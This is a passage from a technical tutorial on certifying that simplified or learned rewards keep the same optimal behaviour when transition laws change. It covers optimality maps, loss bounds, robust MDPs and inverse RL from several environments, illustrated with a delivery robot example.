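3. Re-optimise just beyond each of these points and repeat, until the optimality regions cover all the allowed laws.
4. Do the same for the simplified reward.
5. Lay one map over the other, and certify the laws under which both rewards have the same set of optimal actions in every state.

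For the original version of the delivery robot, the map for the original reward splits at its switch point, p = 0.95, and the map for the delivery-only reward splits at p = 0.90.

| p | Original reward | No ditch penalty | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | long | long | yes |
| 0.90 | long | either | no |
| Between 0.90 and 0.95 | long | short | no |
| 0.95 | either | short | no |
| Above 0.95 | short | short | yes |

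The map for the reward with the doubled ditch penalty splits at p = 0.967, so the certificate for that rewrite leaves out the values from 0.95 to 0.967. If the truck tows the robot back to the depot, the certificate for the delivery-only reward leaves out the values from 0.631 to 0.921. Intersecting the short path's robust ranges under both rewards, as Lou and colleagues compute them, would certify only the values above 0.921. The two maps also certify the values below 0.631, where the old policy is no longer optimal but both rewards lead to the same new policy.

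The expected rewards have to be recalculated for each transition law. If the training averages were reused, the short path would be worth 9.6 under one reward and 9.8 under the other at every p, and every case would pass the test.

The same procedure works with two parameters, but the result is an area instead of an interval. If both p and γ can change, the original reward favours the short path when p is above (1 + γ)/2, and the delivery-only reward favours it when p is above γ. The certificate therefore excludes the wedge

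γ ≤ p ≤ (1 + γ)/2.

At γ = 0.9, the wedge covers values of p from 0.90 to 0.95, as before. At γ = 0.97, it covers values from 0.97 to 0.985, which include the training value. Varying p with γ fixed at 0.9, then varying γ with p fixed at 0.98, would show where those two lines cross the wedge but wouldn't determine its shape.

The computation needed grows quickly with the number of parameters. Even one parameter can require a lot of computation in the worst case. Istace and colleagues cite a family of linear programs from Murty (1980) in which the number of pieces is 2ⁿ. With several parameters, the boundaries are usually curved surfaces, and the number of pieces can grow roughly as the number of boundaries raised to the power of the number of parameters. A grid is easier to program, but the number of tests also grows quickly. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters need 10,000 tests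 and six need a trillion. Istace and colleagues also warn that sampling can miss sudden changes, as it did for the two machines.

The corner test takes much less computation when the rows vary independently. If each uncertain row has two possible outcomes, six rows have 64 corners and twenty rows have about a million. If the same policy is the only optimal one for both rewards at every corner, the two rewards agree on the whole box. The test certifies less than the complete maps do, because it can't certify agreement under laws where both rewards switch to the same new policy. It makes sense to test the corners first, then draw complete maps for the one or two parameters that make the test fail.

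All of these tests need explicit transition probabilities. An engineer with only a simulator can compare the two rewards at individual settings, but can't solve for the switch points between those settings.

### Laws that give the same optimal actions for every reward

Some changes in the transition law leave the optimal actions unchanged for every reward in a given class. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) classifies the pairs of laws for which this holds. If the training and deployment laws form such a pair, two rewards from the class that have the same optimal actions in training also have the same optimal actions in deployment, so there is no need to compute any regions.

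For state-action rewards r(s, a), Batra shows that two laws T and T' form such a pair exactly when some invertible matrix L, whose rows each add up to 1, satisfies

T'(s, a) = [ T(s, a) + (L_s − I_s)/γ ] L⁻¹

for every state and action. Here T(s, a) is a row of probabilities, and L_s and I_s are the rows of L and the identity matrix I for state s. The matrix translates values: if a policy has values V under T, it has values LV under T'.

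The proof uses rewards that make every action optimal. For any list of values v, the reward

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s')

makes every action in state s worth exactly v(s) under T. If T' has the same optimal actions, then every action must also be optimal under T', so all policies have the same values there, say w. The value equations for any one policy give w as a fixed matrix times v. That matrix is L, and since w is the same for all policies, L is too. Writing out the equations row by row gives the condition above.

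T and T' therefore also give every action the same advantage, for every policy and every reward. This result is stronger than one might expect, because the assumption was only about which actions are best, not how much better they are.

Batra's example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions in each, a discount factor of 0.8 and the matrix

L = [ 1.1  −0.1 ]
  [ 0.2   0.8 ].

If an action in state 0 leads back to state 0 with probability x, the matrix changes that probability to (x − 0.075)/0.9. In state 1, a probability x of moving to state 0 becomes (x + 0.05)/0.9. The table shows the result for one possible set of training probabilities.

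| State and action | Probability of state 0 under T | Under T' |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, action a | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| State 0, action b | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| State 1, action a | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| State 1, action b | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for action a in state 0 and nothing for anything else, and always takes action a. The value of state 0 is 2.01 under T and 2.12 under T', but the advantage of action b in state 0 is −0.615 under both. Changing T to T' makes action b slightly better at reaching state 0 relative to action a, but it also reduces the value of being in state 0 instead of state 1, and the two effects cancel exactly.

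To test a given pair of laws, an engineer can pick any policy π, calculate

L = (I − γT'_π)⁻¹(I − γT_π),

and check the condition for every state and action. This shows at once that a change in only one action's probabilities is never harmless for every state-action reward, as long as the agent has another action in that state. A policy that doesn't use the changed action has the same transition matrix before and after, so L is the identity matrix, and the condition then requires that nothing has changed. For the robot, consider a reward of 9.2 for choosing the short path, −10 for being towed and 10 for going from the waypoint to the customer. The short path is worth 9.02 at p = 0.98 and 8.93 at p = 0.97, against 9.0 for the long path, so the robot's choice changes.

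Harmless changes are also rare among all possible ones. If every transition probability is above zero and each of n states has m actions, the transition law has mn(n − 1) free parameters. The laws equivalent to it form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions, which is 1/m of that number. With two states and two actions, the family has two dimensions out of four. A change caused by wear or weather would stay within the family only if it altered all the rows in the right proportions.

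If rewards can depend on the next state, Batra proves that every row must be identical under the two laws in any state with at least two actions. This again follows from next-state averaging. If two rows differ, some choice of rewards averages 0 under one row and 1 under the other. For the robot's short path, rewards of −2 at the customer and 98 in the ditch average 0 at p = 0.98 and 1 at p = 0.97. If all other rewards are zero, the two paths tie under the first law, but only the short path is optimal under the second.

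A row may differ in a state with a single action, but only if rewarding visits to that state never affects any choice. In Batra's example, state 0 has two actions, and both lead to state 0 or state 1 with probability 1/2 each. State 1 has one action, which always leads to state 0 under one law and leads to either state with equal probability under the other. The difference doesn't matter because the agent can't influence where it goes.

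State-only rewards r(s) allow the most freedom. Batra gives another example with two states and two actions. The probabilities of moving to state 1 are as follows.

| State and action | First law | Second law |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, action a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| State 0, action b | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| State 1, action a | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| State 1, action b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under both laws, action b is more likely than action a to lead to state 1 from either state. The agent should therefore choose b if state 1 has the higher reward and a if state 0 does, whatever the exact probabilities. With state-action rewards, the exact probabilities matter because the agent may have to weigh an immediate reward for action a against a better chance of reaching state 1. Choosing b over a raises that chance by 0.4 in state 0 and 0.2 in state 1 under the first law, and by 0.1 and 0.3 under the second. No single matrix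 L can account for both changes.

For state-only rewards, Batra gives a finite test but no formula like the one with L. Two laws are equivalent for these rewards exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of rewards under both. The test compares optimality regions, which here are sets of rewards. The robot's maps also show optimality regions, but those are sets of laws under two rewards.

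These results support writing a simplified reward in terms of states alone where the task allows it, since more changes in the environment then leave its optimal actions unchanged. However, a change that fails Batra's conditions may still leave a particular pair of rewards with the same optimal actions. A fall in p from 0.98 to 0.97 fails them, yet the robot takes the short path at both values under the original reward, the delivery-only reward and the one with the doubled penalty. Batra leaves open how much more the environment can change when the rewards come from a restricted class, such as weighted sums of a few known features.

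## Bounding the loss when sameness cannot be shown

In the previous section's maps, a simplified reward fails wherever it changes the best path, even if the wrong path loses only a thousandth of a point. An engineer who can accept a small loss instead needs a certificate that the loss stays below a specified number of points for every transition law in a stated set.

### A bound that needs no probabilities

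Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ differ by at most ε on every transition. In any run, the first step adds at most ε to the difference between the two returns, the second at most γε, the third at most γ²ε, and so on. The returns therefore differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound holds for every run, so it also holds for the average over runs, for any policy and any transition law.

Now let π₁ be optimal for r₁ and π₂ for r₂, and let J₁ and J₂ be the scores under the two rewards. The loss splits into three parts:

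J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) = [J₁(π₁) − J₂(π₁)] + [J₂(π₁) − J₂(π₂)] + [J₂(π₂) − J₁(π₂)].

The first and last parts each compare a single policy under two rewards, so neither is more than ε/(1 − γ). The middle part is never positive, because π₂ is the best policy for r₂. The loss is therefore at most

2ε/(1 − γ).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same split to bound the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. The split also works when training is imperfect. If the trained policy falls δ points short of the best policy for r₂, the middle part is at most δ, so the bound grows by δ.

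The bound is useful when errors are small and evenly spread, as with rounding. Rounding every reward to the nearest tenth changes it by at most 0.05, so the loss is at most 1 point at γ = 0.9 and at most 10 at γ = 0.99. Without further information, no smaller bound is possible. Suppose an agent chooses between two machines. Under r₁, the first gives 2ε per step and the second gives nothing, while under r₂ both give ε. Because the machines tie under r₂, an agent optimising r₂ can always pick the second, losing 2ε per step under r₁.

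For the delivery robot without the ditch penalty, the bound is useless. The two rewards differ by 10 in the ditch, so ε = 10 and the bound is 200 points, although the robot can never earn more than 10.

A tighter bound uses the range of the error J₂(π) − J₁(π). If the error lies between a and b for every policy π, the same three-part split shows that the loss is at most b − a. Deleting the ditch penalty never lowers a return, and the robot can land in the ditch only once, so the error lies between 0 and 10. This reduces the bound from 200 to 10.

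To get a tighter bound, the engineer has to use what they know about p. The deletion raises the value of the short path by 10(1 − p) and doesn't change the value of the long path. If p is at least 0.90, the error is between 0 and 1, so the robot loses at most 1 point, and it can lose that much at p = 0.90. If p is at least 0.96, the bound is 0.4, although the true loss in that range is zero.

### Shaping and scaling before the comparison

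Shaping or scaling can also make two rewards look further apart than they are. Neither affects the optimal policy, so the engineer may shape and scale the rewards before measuring the difference. As shown earlier, shaping can turn the robot's original reward into one that gives 1 for a delivery by the short path, −19 for the ditch and 0 for both steps of the long path. Doubling the delivery-only reward and shaping it in the same way gives 2, −18 and 0.

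The two rewards now differ by exactly 1 on the short path, whether the robot reaches the customer or the ditch, and are equal on the long path. The loss is therefore at most 1 point at every p, not just above 0.90. Doubling works because it makes the gap between a delivery and the ditch 20 points under both rewards. The reward with the doubled ditch penalty has a gap of 30, so multiplying it by 2/3 brings the gap to 20. The difference on the short path is then −1/3 for both outcomes, and the loss is at most a third of a point at every p.

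In a larger process, a linear program can find the best factor c and potential Φ. It minimises ε subject to

−ε ≤ c r₂(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) − r₁(s, a, s') ≤ ε

for every transition, with c ≥ 0 and Φ = 0 in terminal states. For the delivery-only reward this gives c ≈ 1.97 and ε ≈ 0.33, so the general formula now allows a loss of 6.7 points instead of 200. It is still looser than the bound of 1 because the formula assumes an error in every step forever.

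"Every transition law" here means every law that uses only the transitions in the comparison. If the truck tows the robot back to the depot instead of ending the run, that step is a new transition, and the two shaped rewards differ by 8.1 on it. The bound of 1 no longer holds, and just above p = 0.631 the robot loses 5.3 points. With a neural network, there may be too many transitions to check each one. The largest difference in a sample is only a lower bound on ε, which isn't enough for a certificate.

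### Small differences on average

Fitting procedures usually make the average error small rather than the largest error, and an average depends on probabilities. If the expected rewards for every state and action differ by at most ε under one transition law, the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) is valid only under that law. For example, the flat reward of 9.6 for the short path has no expected error in training, but with it the robot loses 9 points at p = 0.5. Each STARC bound also applies to only one law.

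An average error over the steps of recorded runs is weaker still, because it covers only the states and actions that the recorded policy visited. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) similarly bounds the error in one policy's value, using the average error in the transition law over that policy's visits in the learned model. But the loss involves two policies, and after a shift the re-optimised policy may spend its time in states that were rare in the recordings. An average error therefore can't replace ε in the formula.

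### When the transition law is wrong too

So far we have assumed that the robot re-optimises under the true deployment law. Engineers often have only an estimate of that law, and the error in the estimate adds a second source of loss.

The usual tool for this is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced to study exploration. It compares the value of one policy in two decision processes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, expected rewards differ by at most ε_R, and the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_T for any state and policy. The policy's two values then differ by at most

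ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The squared term makes this bound very loose when γ is high. If 5% of the probability goes to the wrong states, ε_T is 0.1, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is 495, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the usual proof, which lets another 5% go astray in every step until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track how much probability is still in the same place in both processes, which is at least 0.95ᵗ after t steps. This gives the bound

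1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

or 83 in the example. No better bound is possible from the same information. To show this, Lobel and Parr construct a state that earns 1 per step forever in one process. In the other, it earns slightly less and leads to a permanently worthless state with probability ε_T/2 per step. The older version remains in use, for instance in a proof in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

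If the robot optimises a simplified reward under an estimated transition law, the three-part split limits the loss to at most twice the simulation lemma's bound. Simplifying the reward contributes 2ε/(1 − γ) to this limit. The rest comes from error in the estimated law and would remain even with the original reward.

Müller (1997), in *How Does the Value Function of a Markov Decision Process Depend on the Transition Probabilities?*, points out that when a reward depends on the next state, changing the transition probabilities also changes the reward's average, so ε_R has to include this change.

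Müller studies the best attainable value. One theorem compares two transition laws, one of which makes good next states more likely. If the rewards and values increase with the quality of the next state, the best attainable value is at least as high under the better law. A policy computed for the worse law also earns at least its predicted value under the better one. The robot's short path is optimal at p = 0.96, where it is worth 9.2, so it is worth at least 9.2 at any higher p.

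Another theorem limits how much the best value can change, and it works with different measures of distance between probability distributions. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of exactly 100 items but is certain to sell 101. Total variation, which measures how much probability is in the wrong place, treats this small error as the largest possible change. The Kantorovich distance, which measures how far the probability has to move, is only one item. If the shop pays at most $5 per item per period for storage or late delivery, and the discount factor is 0.9, Müller's bound on the change in the best expected cost over two periods is $14 per item of Kantorovich distance.

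*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) bounds how much the best value can shift under other changes. Changing the discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂ shifts the best value by at most |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the largest reward. For the robot, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.97 gives a bound of 233 points, but the best value rises only from 9.6 to 9.7. Bounds that cover every process tend to be this loose for a particular one.

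A derivative can be more informative when the change is small. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019) developed one in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*. They had logistics planning in mind, where planners often leave unlikely events out of the model. They replace a law P with (1 − η)P + ηQ, where Q describes the unlikely event and η is its small probability, and calculate how fast the best value changes as η rises from zero.

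For a robot that trained at p = 1, let Q be the law under which the short path always ends in the ditch. The robot's value then falls at a rate of 20 points per unit of η under the original reward and 10 under the delivery-only reward. With a ditch penalty of 39, the first rate would be 49. An engineer could use these rates to decide which rare events must keep their rewards, but the rates don't show where the policy switches.

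Kern and colleagues calculate the derivative both for a policy that stays fixed and for one that adapts to the new law. The two derivatives are equal if the old policy is the only optimal one. They differ at p = 0.95, where the robot's two paths are equally good. As p falls from there, a robot that keeps to the short path loses value at a rate of 20, while one that can switch to the long path loses nothing.

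Mastin and Jaillet study the loss from computing a policy with estimated probabilities and then using it unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and R and at most a share k of the probability is in the wrong place in any row, the loss is at most

2Rγk / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − k))).

This is twice the bound that Lobel and Parr later proved for the value of one policy, with ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 2k.

To show that losses this large are possible, Mastin and Jaillet construct a choice between two paths, where the estimate is too low for one and too high for the other. In the shortest version, with R = 10 and k = 0.1, path A gives 10 points with probability 0.1 and 1.11 points otherwise, for an average of 2. The estimate moves the 10% chance of 10 points to an outcome worth nothing, so A appears to be worth 1. Path B is actually worth nothing, but the estimate gives it a 10% chance of 10 points, so it also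 appears to be worth 1. A tiny bonus for B then makes the agent choose B and lose 2 points on average. Repeating this construction over three stages without discounting raises the loss to 11.2. Mastin and Jaillet note that such cases are unlikely in practice, since every error has to be in the most harmful direction.

These results address different questions, and the answers can differ for the robot. The last column of the table gives exact figures, not bounds, for a fall in p from 0.98 to 0.92.

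| Result | Question | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2ε/(1 − γ) | How much does re-optimising the simplified reward cost? | 0.6 without the ditch penalty |
| Simulation lemma | How much does the value of one policy change? | 1.2 for the short path |
| Müller | How much does the best attainable value change? | 0.6 |
| Kern and colleagues | How fast does the best value start to change? | 0.2 per 0.01 of p |
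| Mastin and Jaillet | How much does keeping the old policy cost? | 0.6 |

Only the first row concerns simplification. A robot with the original reward would also lose the 0.6 in the last row by staying on the short path.

### Robust decision processes

Another way to deal with an uncertain law is to choose a policy that does as well as possible in the worst case. A robust decision process replaces the single transition law with an uncertainty set, and its Bellman equation becomes

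V(s) = max over a of min over T(· | s, a) of Σ T(s' | s, a) [ r(s, a, s') + γV(s') ],

where the minimum runs over all the rows that the set allows for state s and action a.

This equation is valid only if the rows can vary independently, an assumption called rectangularity. The worst row for each state and action then doesn't depend on the others, so a computer can work backwards one state at a time. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues explain in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* that this assumption makes the problem easy to solve but can make the policy too cautious. Like the corner test, it allows for combinations of conditions that never occur together. Linking the rows avoids this but makes the problem much harder. Even finding the fixed policy with the best weighted average over a finite list of models is NP-hard, so no known algorithm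 solves every large case efficiently.

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, add that the worst case shouldn't be the only concern, because the best guess may well be nearly right. They maximise a weighted sum of performance under the best guess and in the worst case. When only the rewards are uncertain, parametric linear programming finds the best policies for all weights in one pass, so the decision-maker can see the whole tradeoff curve before choosing. In their machine-maintenance example, a policy that raises the expected cost from 16.8 to 18.8 lowers the worst-case cost from 29.3 to 25.7.

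Uncertain transition probabilities are harder because the best action may depend on how the agent reached its current state. In another example by Xu and Mannor, an agent chooses between a certain 5 points and a gamble that gives 8 points under the best-guess law but 4 under the worst-case law. The two laws have equal weight. If the agent arrived by a route that leads to this choice under both laws, the gamble is better, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. But another route leads to the choice only under the worst-case law, so an agent that arrives that way should take the 5 points.

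Robust methods protect a policy against a wrong model, but they don't make two rewards equivalent. Suppose the robot knows only that p is between 0.92 and 0.99. Under the original reward, the short path is worth 8.4 in the worst case, so the robust choice is the long path at 9.0. Under the delivery-only reward, the short path is worth 9.2 in the worst case, so the robust choice is the short path. The bound 2ε/(1 − γ) still holds for worst-case scores, because if two rewards' scores differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) under every law, so do their worst-case scores.

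### Is sensitivity analysis the right tool?

Operations researchers often take a wide optimality region as a sign that a solution is safe to use when the data are uncertain. *Decision making under uncertainty* (Wallace, 2000) challenges this practice. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* (Higle and Wallace, 2003) makes the argument most clearly, using a variant of the furniture company example from the linear-programming section.

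In this version, the company makes a profit on desks and tables but loses $0.60 on every chair. If it knows in advance whether demand will be low, medium or high, the best plan is always to make as many desks and tables as customers will buy, and no chairs. A sensitivity analysis would therefore show that "no chairs" is completely stable. But suppose the company has to buy wood and labour before it knows the demand, and can decide what to make afterwards. The best plan is then to buy enough for 80 desks and 110 tables, and if demand turns out to be low, to make 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs. The chairs recover part of the money already spent on wood and labour. No analysis of the plans for known demand could reveal this value, because none of those plans includes chairs.

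The same thing can happen to a simplified reward. Suppose p is 0.99 on dry days and 0.85 on icy ones, and the two are equally likely. Under both the original and the delivery-only reward, the robot takes the short path on dry days and the long path on icy ones. Now suppose the robot doesn't know which kind of day it is, but can give up 0.3 points to check a thermometer before it sets out.

| | Original reward | No ditch penalty |
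|---|---|---|
| Short path without checking | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Long path without checking | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Check, then choose | 9.1 | 9.15 |

Checking is best under the original reward, although it would lose points if the robot already knew p. With the delivery-only reward, the robot takes the short path without checking and loses 0.7 points. Two optimality maps can therefore agree at p = 0.99 and p = 0.85 even though the simplified reward changes the behaviour of a robot that has to act before it knows which value applies.

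A bound on the loss is less vulnerable to this objection. The argument that gives 2ε/(1 − γ) applies to each run separately, so it also covers hidden weather and policies that react to what the robot has observed. Comparing the original reward with twice the delivery-only reward still works here, but the doubling also applies to the thermometer penalty, which widens the spread of the errors from 1 to 1.3. The loss is therefore at most 1.3 points for any probability of ice, and the actual loss is 0.7.

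Higle and Wallace accept sensitivity analysis when all the uncertainty disappears before anyone has to decide. That condition holds for an engineer who measures the new transition law and then re-optimises the reward, but not for a robot that has to cope with changing weather on its own.

Steimle and colleagues partly defend simpler methods for the harder case. In their tests on machine maintenance, planning for the average model could be close to optimal when the candidate models were similar, while considering them all together brought larger gains when they varied more. Xu and Burer (2015), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming*, extend sensitivity analysis by calculating the best and worst optimal values over a whole set of objective coefficients and right-hand sides. This avoids judging a solution by one coefficient at a time, but it doesn't answer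 Wallace's objection, because each optimal value still assumes that the planner knows the data. For a simplified reward, the practical remedy is to include the hidden weather and any chance to observe it in the model, then compare the rewards there.

### Exact loss regions and medical decision models

Health economists routinely use sensitivity analysis. They model patients moving through states such as healthy, ill and dead, and add up costs and benefits to determine whether a treatment is worth its price. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (Chan and Maaz, 2024) reports that professional societies recommend sensitivity analysis and some policymakers require it.

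The usual method is to vary one parameter at a time. Chan and Maaz cite a 2011 review by Jain and colleagues in which 86% of studies did this, but only 45% varied several parameters together. Studies seldom vary more than two at once, and the ranges are often arbitrary. Some analysts instead draw all the parameters at random from probability distributions, but the choice of distributions can be just as arbitrary.

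Chan and Maaz replace the grid of test values with an exact calculation. The value of a treatment, like that of a policy, is a ratio of polynomials with a positive denominator. Multiplying by the denominators therefore turns a statement such as "treatment A is worth more than treatment B" into a polynomial inequality. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition then divides the parameter space into cells in which each polynomial keeps the same sign. Chan and Maaz applied this method to a published study and found that the treatment was cost-effective for a wider range of parameters than the original analysis had shown. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

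Medical models compare a few fixed treatments, so they don't have to search for the best policy. But once an engineer knows which policy each reward selects in a region, "the loss is at most L" is also a polynomial inequality. Take the robot that returns to the depot after landing in the ditch, and suppose a loss of 0.5 points is acceptable. When p is between 0.631 and 0.921, the delivery-only reward selects the short path and the original reward selects the long one, which is worth 9.0. The loss is acceptable if

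20p − 10 ≥ 8.5 (0.19 + 0.81p),

which is true for p of at least 0.886. Accepting half a point of loss therefore adds the values from 0.886 to 0.921 to the certificate, but those from 0.631 to 0.886 still fail.

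## When one environment is not enough: learning the reward from several

The certificates so far compare a simplified reward with the learned one, so they don't help if the learned reward is wrong under the deployment law because the demonstrations didn't determine it. The engineer then needs more data, ideally from an expert with the same goal in a different environment, or stronger assumptions about the form of the reward.

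### Watching the robot on an icier path

Suppose an expert controls the delivery robot and maximises the return plus an entropy bonus of weight 1. At p = 0.98, the expert takes the short path on about 65% of trips. The logarithm of the odds is 0.6, which is the difference in value between the two paths. An observer learns only this difference about the reward. The original reward fits this difference, but so does a reward of 7.5 for every delivery and nothing for the ditch, because 0.98 × 7.5 − 0.9 × 7.5 = 0.6.

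Suppose the observer also watches the expert at p = 0.92, where the short path is 0.6 points worse than the long one. The expert takes the short path on 35% of trips, while the 7.5-point reward predicts 54%, so the observer can reject that reward. The log-odds of taking the short path fell by 1.2 as p fell by 0.06 from 0.98, so reaching the customer by the short path must be 1.2/0.06 = 20 points better than landing in the ditch. This gap and the short path's 0.6-point advantage at p = 0.98 determine the robot's choice at every p.

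The observer learns the gap more precisely when the two environments differ more. With 1,000 trips in each, the standard error is about 1.6 points. If the second environment had p = 0.97, the error would be about 9 points, nearly half the gap.

### A whole subspace of rewards fits one expert

For a general state-action reward r(s, a) and an entropy weight of 1, the rewards that explain an expert's policy π are exactly those of the form

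r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s'),

where V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives a different reward, and V is then the optimal value function for that reward, including the entropy bonus. With n states and m actions, the reward has mn entries and V has n, so n dimensions remain free however many demonstrations the observer collects.

Any two rewards that fit the expert differ by a function of the form Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s' | s, a) Φ(s'), which is the folded shaping described earlier. These functions make up the shaping subspace of T, which generally changes when the transition law T changes.

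Econometricians found this ambiguity before machine-learning researchers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the finding to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who studied people maximising a reward plus random private shocks. Kang shows that this model produces the same choices as the entropy bonus when the shocks have a standard form. Economists resolve the ambiguity with an anchor action, which is one action per state whose reward the analyst already knows. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the model includes the price of an engine. The anchors determine V, which then determines all the other rewards.

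Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true in the training environment, but the anchors have to be correct for the reward to transfer. Suppose an engineer sets the reward to zero for the long path and for every state where the robot has only one action. The only reward left is 0.6 for choosing the short path, so a robot with that reward prefers the short path at every p.

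### Two experts and the rank condition

If two experts have the same reward under transition laws T₀ and T₁, the remaining ambiguity is the intersection of the two shaping subspaces. It always contains the constants, which are harmless in a process that never ends. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the test for whether anything else remains from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022). Let E be the matrix that copies a value V(s) to every action in s. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

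rank [ E − γT₀   E − γT₁ ] = 2n − 1.

Each half of this matrix has rank n, and the combined rank is 2n minus the dimension of the intersection of the two subspaces. A rank of 2n − 1 therefore means the subspaces share only the constants.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed earlier that the reward must be known up to a constant if it is to transfer exactly to any set of laws that includes all small changes around some law. A more limited set can require less. The robot at p = 0.98 and p = 0.92 fails the rank condition, because the potential of the waypoint W can still take any value. This is harmless as long as only p changes, but it would matter if the long path might stop leading to W.

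### A reward with the wrong sign

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, a learner can only ensure that each expert loses at most some small amount ε₀ under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore aim for ε-transferability, the standard introduced earlier, which requires that under every law in the set, the policy optimal for the learned reward loses at most ε of the true return, including the entropy bonus.

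They show with a small example that the rank condition does not guarantee this. The example has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and a true reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In environment A, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In environment B, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + b.

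In A, actions have no effect, so the expert picks between them at random, as would an expert with the opposite reward. In B, actions have only a slight effect when b is small. At b = 0.01, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 on 49.8% of visits, and an expert with the opposite reward on 50.2%. Telling the two experts apart with 98% confidence takes about 200,000 visits. A learner with less data could easily return the true reward with its sign reversed, even though the rank condition holds for every b above zero.

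In a new environment, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 moves it to state 1, where it stays forever. The true reward favours moving to state 1. With the reversed reward, an agent in state 0 stays there with probability 96% at each step and loses about 9.6 points. An agent that starts in state 1 loses nothing, so with both starts equally likely the average loss is 4.81. (The paper's formula for the new law has state 1 where it should have state 0, but the figure of 4.81 is correct for the law described here.)

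### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with the angle between the two shaping subspaces. In the two-state example, a reward has four entries, so it is a point in four-dimensional space. Ignoring constants leaves three dimensions, in which each shaping subspace is a line through zero. Unlimited data from one expert narrows the reward to a line parallel to that expert's shaping subspace. A second expert gives another line, and the reward lies where the two cross.

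With finite data, each line becomes a tube. The tubes overlap only in a small region around the true reward if the lines cross at a wide angle, but if the lines are almost parallel, the overlap is long and thin and can include rewards far from the true one. With tubes of radius ρ and an angle θ between them, the learned reward can be as far as ρ/sin(θ/2) from the true one. At b = 0.01, the angle is about 0.4 degrees and the error can reach about 310ρ. At b = 0.75, the largest possible value, the angle is about 36 degrees and the error can reach only about 3ρ.

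Principal angles extend this idea to subspaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. For two transition laws, the first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The rank condition therefore depends on the second angle, θ₂, and holds exactly when θ₂ is above zero.

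A large change in the transition law doesn't necessarily produce a large angle. Environment A and environment B with b = 0 have very different next-state probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, but the same shaping subspace. The change has to alter how the actions differ from each other. Small changes, however, always produce small angles, since the sine of the largest one is at most

γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/m) × ‖T₀ − T₁‖,

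where the last factor is the spectral norm, a measure of the size of the difference between the laws.

An engineer who knows both transition laws can compute the angles with a standard matrix decomposition before collecting any demonstrations, and use them to choose a useful second environment. If the laws are estimates, errors in them are multiplied by up to γ/(1 − γ) × √(n/m) in the sine of each angle. At γ = 0.99 with as many states as actions, this factor is 99, so an angle of a few degrees may be due entirely to estimation error.

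### What two experts guarantee, and what one does

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem concerns two experts who each lose at most ε₀ under the learned reward. That reward is then ε-transferable to every transition law, with

ε = ε₀ / [ η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ].

Here σ measures how strongly a change in the reward shows up in behaviour, and η measures how strongly the entropy bonus limits behaviour's response to such a change. The proof first shows that, because each expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward, that reward must be within √(2ε₀/σ) of the true one, apart from shaping. The tube argument then turns these two distances into one that ignores only constants. Finally, the loss under any law is at most that distance squared, divided by 2η.

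The other theorem covers a single expert under law T₀. The learned reward is ε-transferable to a particular law T with

ε = (2/η) × max{ 2ε₀/σ, D² sin² θ_max },

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between T₀ and T, and D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the braces, but not the second. The angle therefore has opposite roles in the two theorems. Two training environments should be far apart, while a reward from a single environment is only safe in environments close to it.

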